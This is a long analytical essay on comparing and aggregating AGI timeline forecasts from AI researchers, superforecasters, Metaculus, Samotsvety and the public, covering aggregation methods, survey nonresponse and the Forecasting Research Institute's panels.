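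Suppose one forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and another is 80% sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2070. Averaging their years gives an 80% range of 2045 to 2055. Averaging their probabilities gives a range of about 2032 to 2068. If both forecasters are estimating the same date and make errors in opposite directions, the narrower range may be the better prediction.

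Later evidence is less favourable to averaging quantiles. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment. Of the three methods he compared, averaging quantiles produced the most precise forecasts but made them less accurate statistically. In 28 of the 49 studies, he could reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the averaged forecasts were statistically accurate. A method that worked well for professional economic forecasters therefore does not work well for experts in general. It also has a more basic problem for AGI, because some experts answer "never", which has no counterpart in a forecast of next year's inflation.

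*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that taking the median of experts' forecasts gives better calibration than averaging their probabilities if the experts are independent and each is well calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. AGI forecasters are not independent, since Metaculus users can see the current estimate and Samotsvety's members discuss the question together. They are probably not all well calibrated either, since ESPAI's two randomly assigned question formats produced such different dates that at least one of the two groups of respondents must be poorly calibrated.

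Samotsvety's 2023 post links to advice that forecasters should pool forecasts using the geometric mean of odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues against this method using the case of two experts who give 1% and 10%. According to the essay, a reader who does not know which expert to trust should use the average, 5.5%, rather than the 3.2% that the odds method produces. The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the combined probability is 5.5%. If each expert has seen different evidence, a combined forecast should take account of both sets, and there is no particular reason to think the average of the probabilities is correct.

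The idea that forecasters hold different evidence also motivates extremizing, which pushes a group's probability away from 50%. A common method is to raise the group's odds to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, a probability of 30% falls to about 22%. A probability of 50% stays the same, because its odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. Extremizing a timeline therefore leaves its 50% year unchanged and moves the other dates towards it. With the same power of 1.5, the new 10% year would be the year in which the original curve reached 19%.

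Extremizing seems to have brought Metaculus little benefit. Until November 2024, the site calculated a second estimate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, this estimate had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community estimate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

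Selecting the best forecasters did not help either. The post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* used Metaculus data on yes-or-no questions to compare the whole community with groups of its 5 to 30 most accurate members. The small groups almost always did worse on average than everyone combined, although they did better than all the remaining forecasters.

These results are a guide to predicting events, and they come from questions that have already resolved. Nobody can yet check which method works best for AGI dates decades away. Knowing the best method for prediction would still not settle how to describe a community's opinion, because an accurate forecast may misrepresent what the members believe. In the example of the two forecasters, averaging their years gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2045 and 2055, though both think it almost certainly will not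 arrive in that decade. Similarly, extremizing is designed to produce a probability more confident than the average of the members' own probabilities.

The mean probability is the expected answer of a member chosen at random, and the median is the probability that divides the community in half. Neither is a more correct description of the community, but the mean has a practical advantage because the formulas for nonresponse bias apply to it directly. When comparing two communities, using the same method for both matters more than the choice of method, and an analyst who has the individual answers can easily report the mean and the median. If the gap between the two means differs in size from the gap between the two medians, the communities differ in how their opinions are distributed, not just in whether they expect AGI earlier or later.

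### What published timelines combine

Published AGI dates come from at least five different procedures:

| Forecast | What each member contributes | How the analysts combine it | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Three year-probability pairs, turned into a curve | Mean of probabilities | 2047 |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis | The same, with HLMI and FAOL merged | Median | 2073 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | A 50% year | Mean of years | 2041 |
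| Epoch AI's figure for Samotsvety | A curve fitted to the member's answers | Geometric mean of odds | 2043 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | A full probability curve | Combination that favours recent forecasts | April 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | A 50% year, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Median | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | A 50% year | Median | 2040 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | An HLMI date | Median | 2030 |

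Combining the forecasts of the same eight Samotsvety members gives a date of 2038 (their median), 2041 or 2043, depending on the procedure. This five-year range is small compared with the sixteen-year gap between AI researchers and Metaculus in 2023, but larger than the four-year gap between researchers and Samotsvety that the ESPAI paper implies.

Samotsvety has also changed how it combines forecasts. Samotsvety (2022) collected answers from 11 members, removed the highest and the lowest, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The individual answers ranged from 10% to 70%, and the combined forecast was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2023 the team used a plain average and gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. The change of method probably explains little of the rise in probability, since the two methods gave almost identical probabilities in 2023. But the definition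 of AGI also changed, from AI that can cheaply replace human labour to AI that can pass a demanding Turing test.

In its FAQ, Metaculus describes its community estimate in general as the median of forecasts "weighted by recency", but elsewhere it refers to "a median or a weighted aggregate", depending on the kind of question. The AGI date may therefore be the 50% point of an average of people's curves, as in ESPAI, rather than the median of their individual dates. A median can also move without anyone changing their mind. In the FAQ's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the site displays 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the estimate falls to 50%.

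*Metaculus and medians*, another online post, quotes a user's complaint about this kind of system. Giving everyone one vote and taking the median mostly excludes wild guesses, but it also gives someone who knows the subject well no more weight than someone who is bluffing. A betting market would let the better-informed person stake more money.

The figures for other probabilities are even easier to confuse than the 50% dates. In ESPAI, "10% by 2027" means that respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 10% by that year. In the AI Digest survey, "90% by 2040" means that nine out of ten participants expected HLMI by then. A group could produce the second result if everyone was unsure but agreed on 2040 as the most likely date, even if they gave HLMI only about a 50% chance by then. The 90% figure from that survey is therefore not comparable with a 90% year from ESPAI or Samotsvety.

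Literature reviews may add another round of averaging. For its review, Epoch AI asked its own staff how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on AGI, then converted the answers into weights and averaged the published forecasts. The overall estimate therefore partly reflects the staff's opinions about whom to trust, and Epoch AI warns against reading the weights too literally.

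Future ESPAI results may also use a different method from past ones. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to analyse later rounds with his code, which can reproduce both the published method and his own. If the next headline date came from his preferred settings and readers compared it with 2047, researchers' forecasts would appear to have moved about 26 years later, even if they had all given the same answers as in 2023. To measure a real change, AI Impacts would have to analyse the old and new answers with the same settings.

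## Studies that put the same questions to several groups

Researchers can avoid many problems of comparing separate surveys by giving several groups the same questionnaire at the same time and combining each group's answers in the same way. Any remaining gap between the groups cannot come from differences in wording, format, date or aggregation. Such differences can have large effects. Within ESPAI, wording alone produced a 69-year gap, and format produced a 17-year gap.

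Organisers of these studies still have to recruit each group differently. They find computer scientists through author lists, superforecasters through a company that keeps track of them, and the public through a website that pays people to answer surveys. If the resulting biases differ, using the same questionnaire won't reduce the error they introduce into the comparison. Answers to the same question may also not be comparable across groups, for example if members of the public misread a complicated question more often than experts do.

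The Forecasting Research Institute ran or helped run the three main studies of this kind: a 2022 tournament, a panel that began in 2025, and a 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so the dates its participants forecast are now mainly of historical interest. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

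Most participants did not forecast when advanced AI would arrive. About 40% of the superforecasters and a quarter of the experts did, and only nine of those experts specialised in AI. The question described a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old Atari game. Even fewer people answered another question, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

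In the following months, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts answered a follow-up survey. The table gives each group's median answer, with the number of people in brackets:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: year of advanced AI | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 14 years |
| Tournament: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 25 points |
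| Tournament: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 10 points |
| Follow-up: AGI by 2070 | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 12 points |
| Tournament: world economy grows over 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 14 points |
| Follow-up: the same growth question | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 7 points |

The experts expected faster progress on every question, but the answers to the growth question suggest that the tournament exaggerated the difference. That question was in both surveys, and the gap was half as large in the follow-up. The superforecasters' median hardly changed when the number of respondents more than doubled. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10% when the number of experts responding rose from 10 to 58, and among AI specialists it fell from 25% (5 people) to 5% (23 people). The experts who chose to forecast growth in the tournament may therefore have been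 unusually optimistic about AI.

The change in who answered may not fully explain the fall, because the follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. The institute could separate these explanations by comparing the follow-up answers of the 10 experts who had forecast growth in the tournament with those of the other 48. If the 10 still gave much higher probabilities, selection would be the main cause.

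The AGI answers are harder to compare. The superforecasters' median date of 2060 implies at least a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2070, but in the follow-up they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. The follow-up also defined AGI much more strictly, as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as profoundly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so the outcomes so far do not show which group to trust.

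### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has sent roughly monthly surveys to experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how the institute recruited them:

- **Computer scientists** were highly cited AI researchers of various ages, or authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences.
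- **Economists** had written highly cited papers on AI and technology, attended economics conferences on AI, or belonged to an existing panel of prominent economists.
- **Industry staff** had contributed to leading AI models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money.
- **Policy researchers** worked at think tanks and similar organisations prominent in debates about AI.
- **Superforecasters** came from Good Judgment Inc., a company that maintains a list of them.
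- **Members of the public** had been especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a paid survey platform.

Murphy and colleagues do not give a response rate for each group, but their counts allow rough estimates:

| Group | People on the recruitment list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8% |
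| Economists | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Public | over 2,600 | 1,400 | at most 54% |

The table includes 280 of the panel's 339 experts. Many of the other 59 were probably among the 172 people invited because earlier invitees had recommended them. The institute also moved people between groups if their current job did not match the list on which it had found them. After these additions and moves, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

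Nearly every superforecaster the institute invited took part, so nonresponse can hardly have biased their results. In most categories of experts, however, at least nine out of ten of those listed did not take part, and their views are unknown.

Pay also differed, with experts receiving about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. If payment draws in people with little interest in AI, as the research on topic interest predicts, the size of this effect may differ between groups.

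#### Dropout

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure seems too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey, and only 339 answered any of the first three, so the fall was at most 18%. Between the second and third waves, losses ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers.

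Dropout has stayed fairly low since then. In April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters completed the eighth wave after also completing the first, about two-thirds of the 399 who had taken part in any of the first three waves.

#### Reweighting

The institute reweights the experts by age, gender, continent, education, years of experience, employment at a top AI lab, and affiliation with effective altruism. The last two are unusual, and they are useful because they are more likely than gender or continent to be related to a person's AGI timeline. The institute also gives the four kinds of expert equal weight.

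People affiliated with effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as other experts to take part. The institute defined affiliation broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety. Employees of top labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely as others to take part.

Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting did not meaningfully change the overall results. One possible reason is that the two corrections offset each other. If effective altruists and lab employees were separate groups that both expected AGI ten years sooner than other experts, having too many effective altruists would make the unweighted mean 1.4 years too early, while having too few lab employees would make it one year too late. Correcting both would move the mean by less than half a year. The stable results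 therefore do not show that effective altruists hold the same views as other experts. The weights also cannot correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents who share the same traits.

The institute adjusts its public sample to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and political party. It also made an extra effort to recruit Republicans over 50 and people with no more than a high-school education, because too few had joined at first. These steps correct the sample's demographics, but its members are still people who do online surveys for money and had stuck with demanding forecasting projects. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused answers explained the public's forecasts, and found that members of the public who had been accurate in other studies did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than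 those who had been inaccurate.

The institute does not reweight the superforecasters.

### What the panel's groups expect

In the eighth wave, experts and superforecasters forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms top-10% professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, but this hardly affects the gap, because both groups gave the condition a median probability of 80%.

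Nonresponse among experts could easily account for a three-year gap. About 7% of the people on the expert recruitment lists took part. If the other 93% expected AGI just over three years sooner, on average, than the experts who answered, the whole group's mean date would be three years earlier. This calculation uses means and the published dates are medians, so it is only a guide. The gap is therefore too small to show that superforecasters expect AGI sooner than experts do.

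The institute's summary of the eighth wave gives no AGI date for the public or for each kind of expert. The ninth wave, which ran until 10 June 2026, dealt with risks from AI and produced no new AGI dates. But other questions show how the three groups compare. The table combines results from the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*:

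| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Length of software task AI can do with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
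| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts in every row. The public differed sharply from them in two rows, but its forecast for 2026 was almost the same as the experts', and it expected highly valued tiny companies slightly earlier than the other groups did. The seven-year gap between the public and the experts on 8-hour tasks therefore comes mostly from different views about how quickly progress will continue after 2026.

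AI came close to the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 before the eighth survey closed. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. Panelists who answered after that date had information that earlier respondents lacked. If the three groups tended to answer at different times, they would have had different evidence, even in a three-week survey.

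#### How superforecasters moved towards the experts

In 2022, superforecasters gave a later AGI date than experts did, but the order has since reversed. Changes in the definition of AGI and in the expert group could explain the reversal, but answers to LEAP's repeated questions provide evidence that superforecasters did change their minds.

In both the first and eighth waves, the panel asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the mean ratings were:

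| Group | First wave (2025) | Eighth wave (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, while the gap between experts and the public grew. Since the same people answered both times, neither recruitment nor dropout can explain these changes. We cannot infer from these changes what happened between 2022 and 2025, but they make it more plausible that superforecasters' AGI dates have also moved towards the experts'.

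### The dispute over what LEAP asked

The first wave included three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The institute originally reported in its white paper that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

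The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress, rather than asking for those probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may imply a chance of victory far higher than 55%.

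titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the consequences. The error can go either way, depending on what a forecaster expects of the panel. Suppose someone thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and that 10% will choose it if not. If this person gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, the average share they expect is

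0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *p*

An answer of 23% would then mean that *p* is about 16%. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average expected share. If it used absolute error, the same person's best answer would be 10%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. If some people gave a probability and others gave a predicted share, it is unclear exactly what the average of 23% measures.

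The institute asked the question this way so that it could reward accurate forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to count the panelists' votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the white paper, also argued that it is useful to ask stubborn people what their peers will conclude. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are useful but recommended also asking directly for the probability of each scenario.

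One of the authors initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, but by 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the white paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results, since it concerned one question out of 18.

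The mistake matters for comparisons between groups mainly if some groups misread the question more often than others. titotal thought the public was especially unlikely to have understood it. If so, two groups with the same beliefs could have given different average answers to the same question.

The forum post's original complaint was that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress, which might have led respondents to expect more than they otherwise would. One of the white paper's authors replied that "best matching" allowed for slower progress, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Researchers could test for this effect by giving randomly chosen panelists a version whose slowest scenario has almost no progress. If this lowered every group's forecasts by the same amount, the comparison between groups would still be valid.

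The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the main mistake because it asks for the probability and date of a definite event, agreement by more than half of panelists that AGI exists. But forecasters' answers still depend on how quickly they expect panelists to recognize AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks most panelists will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. ESPAI instead asks when HLMI will be feasible, which may be part of the reason LEAP's date of 2050 is later than ESPAI's 2047.

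### Economists and people who work on AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 24 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and made economic forecasts under different scenarios, but they were not asked for an AGI date.

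The researchers wanted 50 people from industry and 50 from policy, and had to send a large number of invitations to get about half that many:

| Group | Invitations before removing duplicates | Respondents | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry | 2,209 | 27 | 1.2% |
| AI policy | 594 | 24 | 4.0% |

The true response rates are probably somewhat higher, because some people appeared on more than one list and some invitations may never have arrived. After the survey closed, the researchers also used an AI system to check who met their criteria and to assign people to groups, so the final counts may leave out some people who answered. Even if the true industry rate were three times as high, more than 96% of the people invited would be missing from the results.

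The economists came from several lists, including authors of highly cited papers, speakers at events about AI and the economy, staff of the top 100 economics institutions, and Nobel laureates. Based on these lists, there were an estimated 2,400 to 3,200 invitations before removing duplicates, which implies a response rate of 2% to 3%. The researchers had hoped for 150 economists. They recruited superforecasters through existing contacts and the public through CloudResearch Connect, which LEAP also uses.

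The groups also differed in gender and age. About 95% of the superforecasters were men, compared with about 70% of the industry and policy respondents and 52% of the public. None of the policy researchers was 55 or older. A difference between two groups' answers could therefore reflect age or gender as well as expertise.

The groups gave similar economic forecasts. The median respondent in each group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and annual US economic growth of about 2.5%, compared with typical official and private medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. Economists' modest growth forecasts do not seem to result from dismissing AI, since the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress in AI. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within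 them.

This agreement is only moderately strong evidence that the communities hold the same views. With 27 respondents, a 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the 8th lowest answer to the 20th, so the survey could easily miss a real difference between industry staff and economists. It could also miss a difference if the industry staff who ignored the invitation, perhaps because they were busiest building AI, expect much faster change than those who answered.

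The groups differed more clearly on what governments should do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. People can evidently make similar forecasts but want different policies, so a community's policy demands are a poor guide to its timelines.

### Which group differences hold up

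The difference between experts and the public is the best supported. In LEAP's first three waves, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. Later waves found differences in the same direction on most questions, including the seven-year gap on 8-hour software tasks. Selection bias could produce this pattern only if several separate efforts to recruit experts all favoured people who expect faster progress, or if the public sample favoured people who expect slower progress. But the public sample were people who use computers for paid work and have shown an interest in forecasting, which seems more likely to make its forecasts too fast than too slow.

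Experts and superforecasters now differ little, and the direction of the difference depends on the question. In the first four waves of LEAP, experts usually expected more progress where the two groups disagreed. By the eighth wave, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts did for both AGI and 8-hour software tasks. The 14-year gap from 2022 therefore does not describe the current difference between these communities.

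Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three waves, and Murphy and colleagues found that the differences were rarely statistically significant. Modest differences are hard to detect in small groups, and the categories overlap, as the institute's moving people between them to match their current jobs shows. But a gap of several decades, for example between economists and computer scientists, would probably have shown up in their forecasts of AI progress. The three studies are not fully independent, because they all draw on the small population of superforecasters and the two recent ones used similar lists to find experts.

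Agreement between groups doesn't mean that their forecasts are accurate. Todd reports that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, far sooner than either experts or the public had expected. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November it proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Comparing answers to a shared questionnaire can show that experts were closer than the public on FrontierMath, but it can't show an error that all the groups share until the outcome is known.

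None of these studies includes Metaculus forecasters or people worried about AI risk as separate groups, although the widest published gaps involve them. LEAP could partly fix this without recruiting anyone, because the institute already records which experts are affiliated with effective altruism. They make up 28% of respondents, which would be roughly 95 of the 339 experts, more than the number of economists on the panel. If the institute published their AGI dates separately from those of the other experts, it would be the first comparison of the two groups with the same question wording, survey date and aggregation method.

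## Spread within groups compared with the distance between them

A ten-year gap between two communities is large if the members of each give nearly the same date, and small if members of the same community differ by fifty years. Timeline charts can make this hard to judge, because similar-looking bands may stand for three different widths. The table shows all three for HLMI in ESPAI 2023, among people who gave the number of years until fixed probabilities:

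| Width | What it describes | HLMI in ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty | How unsure a typical member is | 10% chance within 5 years, 90% within 50 |
| Disagreement | How far apart the members' own dates lie | Middle 70% of the 50% dates: 7 to 50 years away |
| Confidence interval | How precisely the sample fixes the group's central date | Median of 20 years, plus or minus about 1.6 |

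The first two rows use the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated. The confidence interval is an estimate for about 850 respondents and assumes a smooth spread of answers, although many people gave round numbers.

The other question format shows the same contrast. The middle 70% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years between 4% and 75%, while the 95% confidence interval around the average answer of 35% runs only from about 33% to 37%. Treating that narrow interval as a sign of consensus would badly misrepresent what researchers believe.

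Only the confidence interval shrinks as a survey grows, and halving it takes about four times as many respondents. ESPAI had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, and the band around its average curve narrowed. Grace and colleagues warn in the chart's caption that the narrower band reflects the larger sample, not convergence in respondents' predictions. They also drew a random selection of individual curves behind the average to show the range. The interval is calculated as if respondents were a random sample of researchers, so it leaves out any nonresponse bias.

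### Dividing the variation into uncertainty and disagreement

Individual uncertainty and disagreement both widen a group's combined forecast. The law of total variance separates their contributions. Pick a member of the group at random, then pick a date at random from that member's forecast. The variance of the date (the square of its standard deviation) is

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

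or, in symbols,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*])

The variance of a group's combined forecast is the average variance of its members' forecasts plus the variance of their means. Suppose a group has two members, whose forecasts for AGI have means of 20 and 40 years from now and standard deviations of 10 years each. The average variance is 100. Each mean is 10 years from the overall mean of 30, so the variance of the means is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from each member's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them, and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 years.

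Averaging the members' probability distributions gives the same result as picking a member at random and then drawing a date from that member's forecast. The spread of the averaged curve therefore combines each member's uncertainty with the disagreement between members, and the curve alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

Murphy and colleagues applied this formula to the first three waves of LEAP. Panelists gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each quantity, and the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers. Across all questions of this kind, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement 51%. Among the public, uncertainty made up 37%, so they disagreed more than experts did, relative to the doubt they expressed about their own forecasts.

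The balance varies by question and by forecast year. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030, as the total variation grew. Murphy and colleagues caution that the fitted distributions may be unreliable in the tails, because forecasters gave no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th.

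None of those questions asked for an AGI date, but the ESPAI answers allow a rough estimate for HLMI. A few answers of "never" would dominate the variance of the number of years, so it is better to use the logarithm of the number of years and estimate its spread from percentiles. Fitting a lognormal distribution, which assumes that the logarithms follow a bell curve, to the table above gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 for a typical respondent's uncertainty and 0.95 for disagreement between respondents. When squared, these make up about 47% and 53% of the total variance, close to the LEAP result.

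#### The economics study

Karger and colleagues, in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects, split the variation further by scenario. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios of AI progress into one and divided the total variance into four parts:

1. each person's uncertainty about the economy once the scenario is known
2. disagreement about the economy in the same scenario
3. each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
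4. disagreement about how likely each scenario is

Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects annual growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Their disagreements about the chance of rapid progress and about growth in each scenario make up only 14% of the total variance, although they seem sharp. Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 78%.

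The real answers looked quite different. For economists and AI experts together, the shares were:

| Outcome | Uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
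| Labour force participation, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 71.5% | 27.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Individual uncertainty of both kinds made up 84% of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, much more than in LEAP. This is probably because experts' central forecasts were close together compared with the range each expert considered plausible. The middle half of experts put growth between 2% and 3%, but the typical expert's own 10th to 90th percentile range was 1.0% to 4.1%. Experts anchor their central forecasts of growth to a long record that doesn't exist for AGI, so the LEAP and ESPAI results are a better guide to how much people disagree about timelines.

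Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress contributed almost nothing to the spread in growth forecasts, mainly because experts expected the economy to look fairly similar with or without it. Two economists can hold very different AI timelines and give nearly the same growth forecast, so growth forecasts are a poor substitute for asking about AGI directly. The exact shares are less certain than their decimal places imply. For growth in 2030, the researchers dropped 7% of economists' forecasts and 22% of AI experts' from this analysis.

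### How spread alone can separate two groups

Under mean aggregation, two groups with the same central date can still appear to have different timelines. Take two invented groups whose members' 50% dates both have a median of 25 years. In the united group, 80% of members put their 50% date between 17 and 37 years away. In the divided group, the same share runs from 7 to 90 years. Every member is equally unsure, with an 80% range from about half to about twice their own 50% date. If all these distributions are lognormal, the combined forecasts are:

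| Group and method | 10% point | 25% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United, mean | 12 years | 17 years | 25 years | 53 years |
| Divided, mean | 6 years | 12 years | 25 years | 105 years |
| Either group, median | 13 years | 18 years | 25 years | 47 years |

The divided group reaches 10% six years sooner because a minority of its members expect AGI very soon, and it reaches 90% half a century later because another minority expect it very late. It therefore appears to have shorter timelines when the groups are compared at 10% and longer ones when they are compared at 90%. The 25% point, which 80,000 Hours uses, differs by five years. Median aggregation gives both groups the same curve, which removes the spurious gap but also hides a real difference in how much the members disagree.

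Greater individual uncertainty widens an averaged curve in the same way. If a community's averaged curve reaches 10% early, this may mean that the community expects AGI sooner, that its members disagree more, or that each member is less sure. Readers need the individual answers to distinguish these explanations.

### How far two groups overlap

Suppose the median date is 20 years away in group A and 30 years away in group B. Dates in both groups are lognormal, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, about the same as in ESPAI. The middle half of the dates then runs from 10 to 39 years away in group A and from 15 to 59 in group B.

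The two distributions share about 84% of their area. If we draw one person at random from each group, the person from group A gives the earlier date about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the logarithms of the dates. Comparing one randomly chosen member of each community would put the groups in the wrong order about 39% of the time, and comparing well-known individuals carries much the same risk.

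LEAP provides real examples. Murphy and colleagues report a statistic called Cliff's δ, which is the probability that a random member of one group gives a higher forecast than a random member of another, minus the probability of the reverse. Halving it and adding 50% gives the chance that the first person's forecast is higher, if ties count as half:

| Forecast | Group medians | Chance that the expert's forecast is higher |
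|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Experts 18%, public 10% | About 65% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | Experts 20%, public 12% | 63% |
| The same | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | About 69% |
| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 45% | About 39% |

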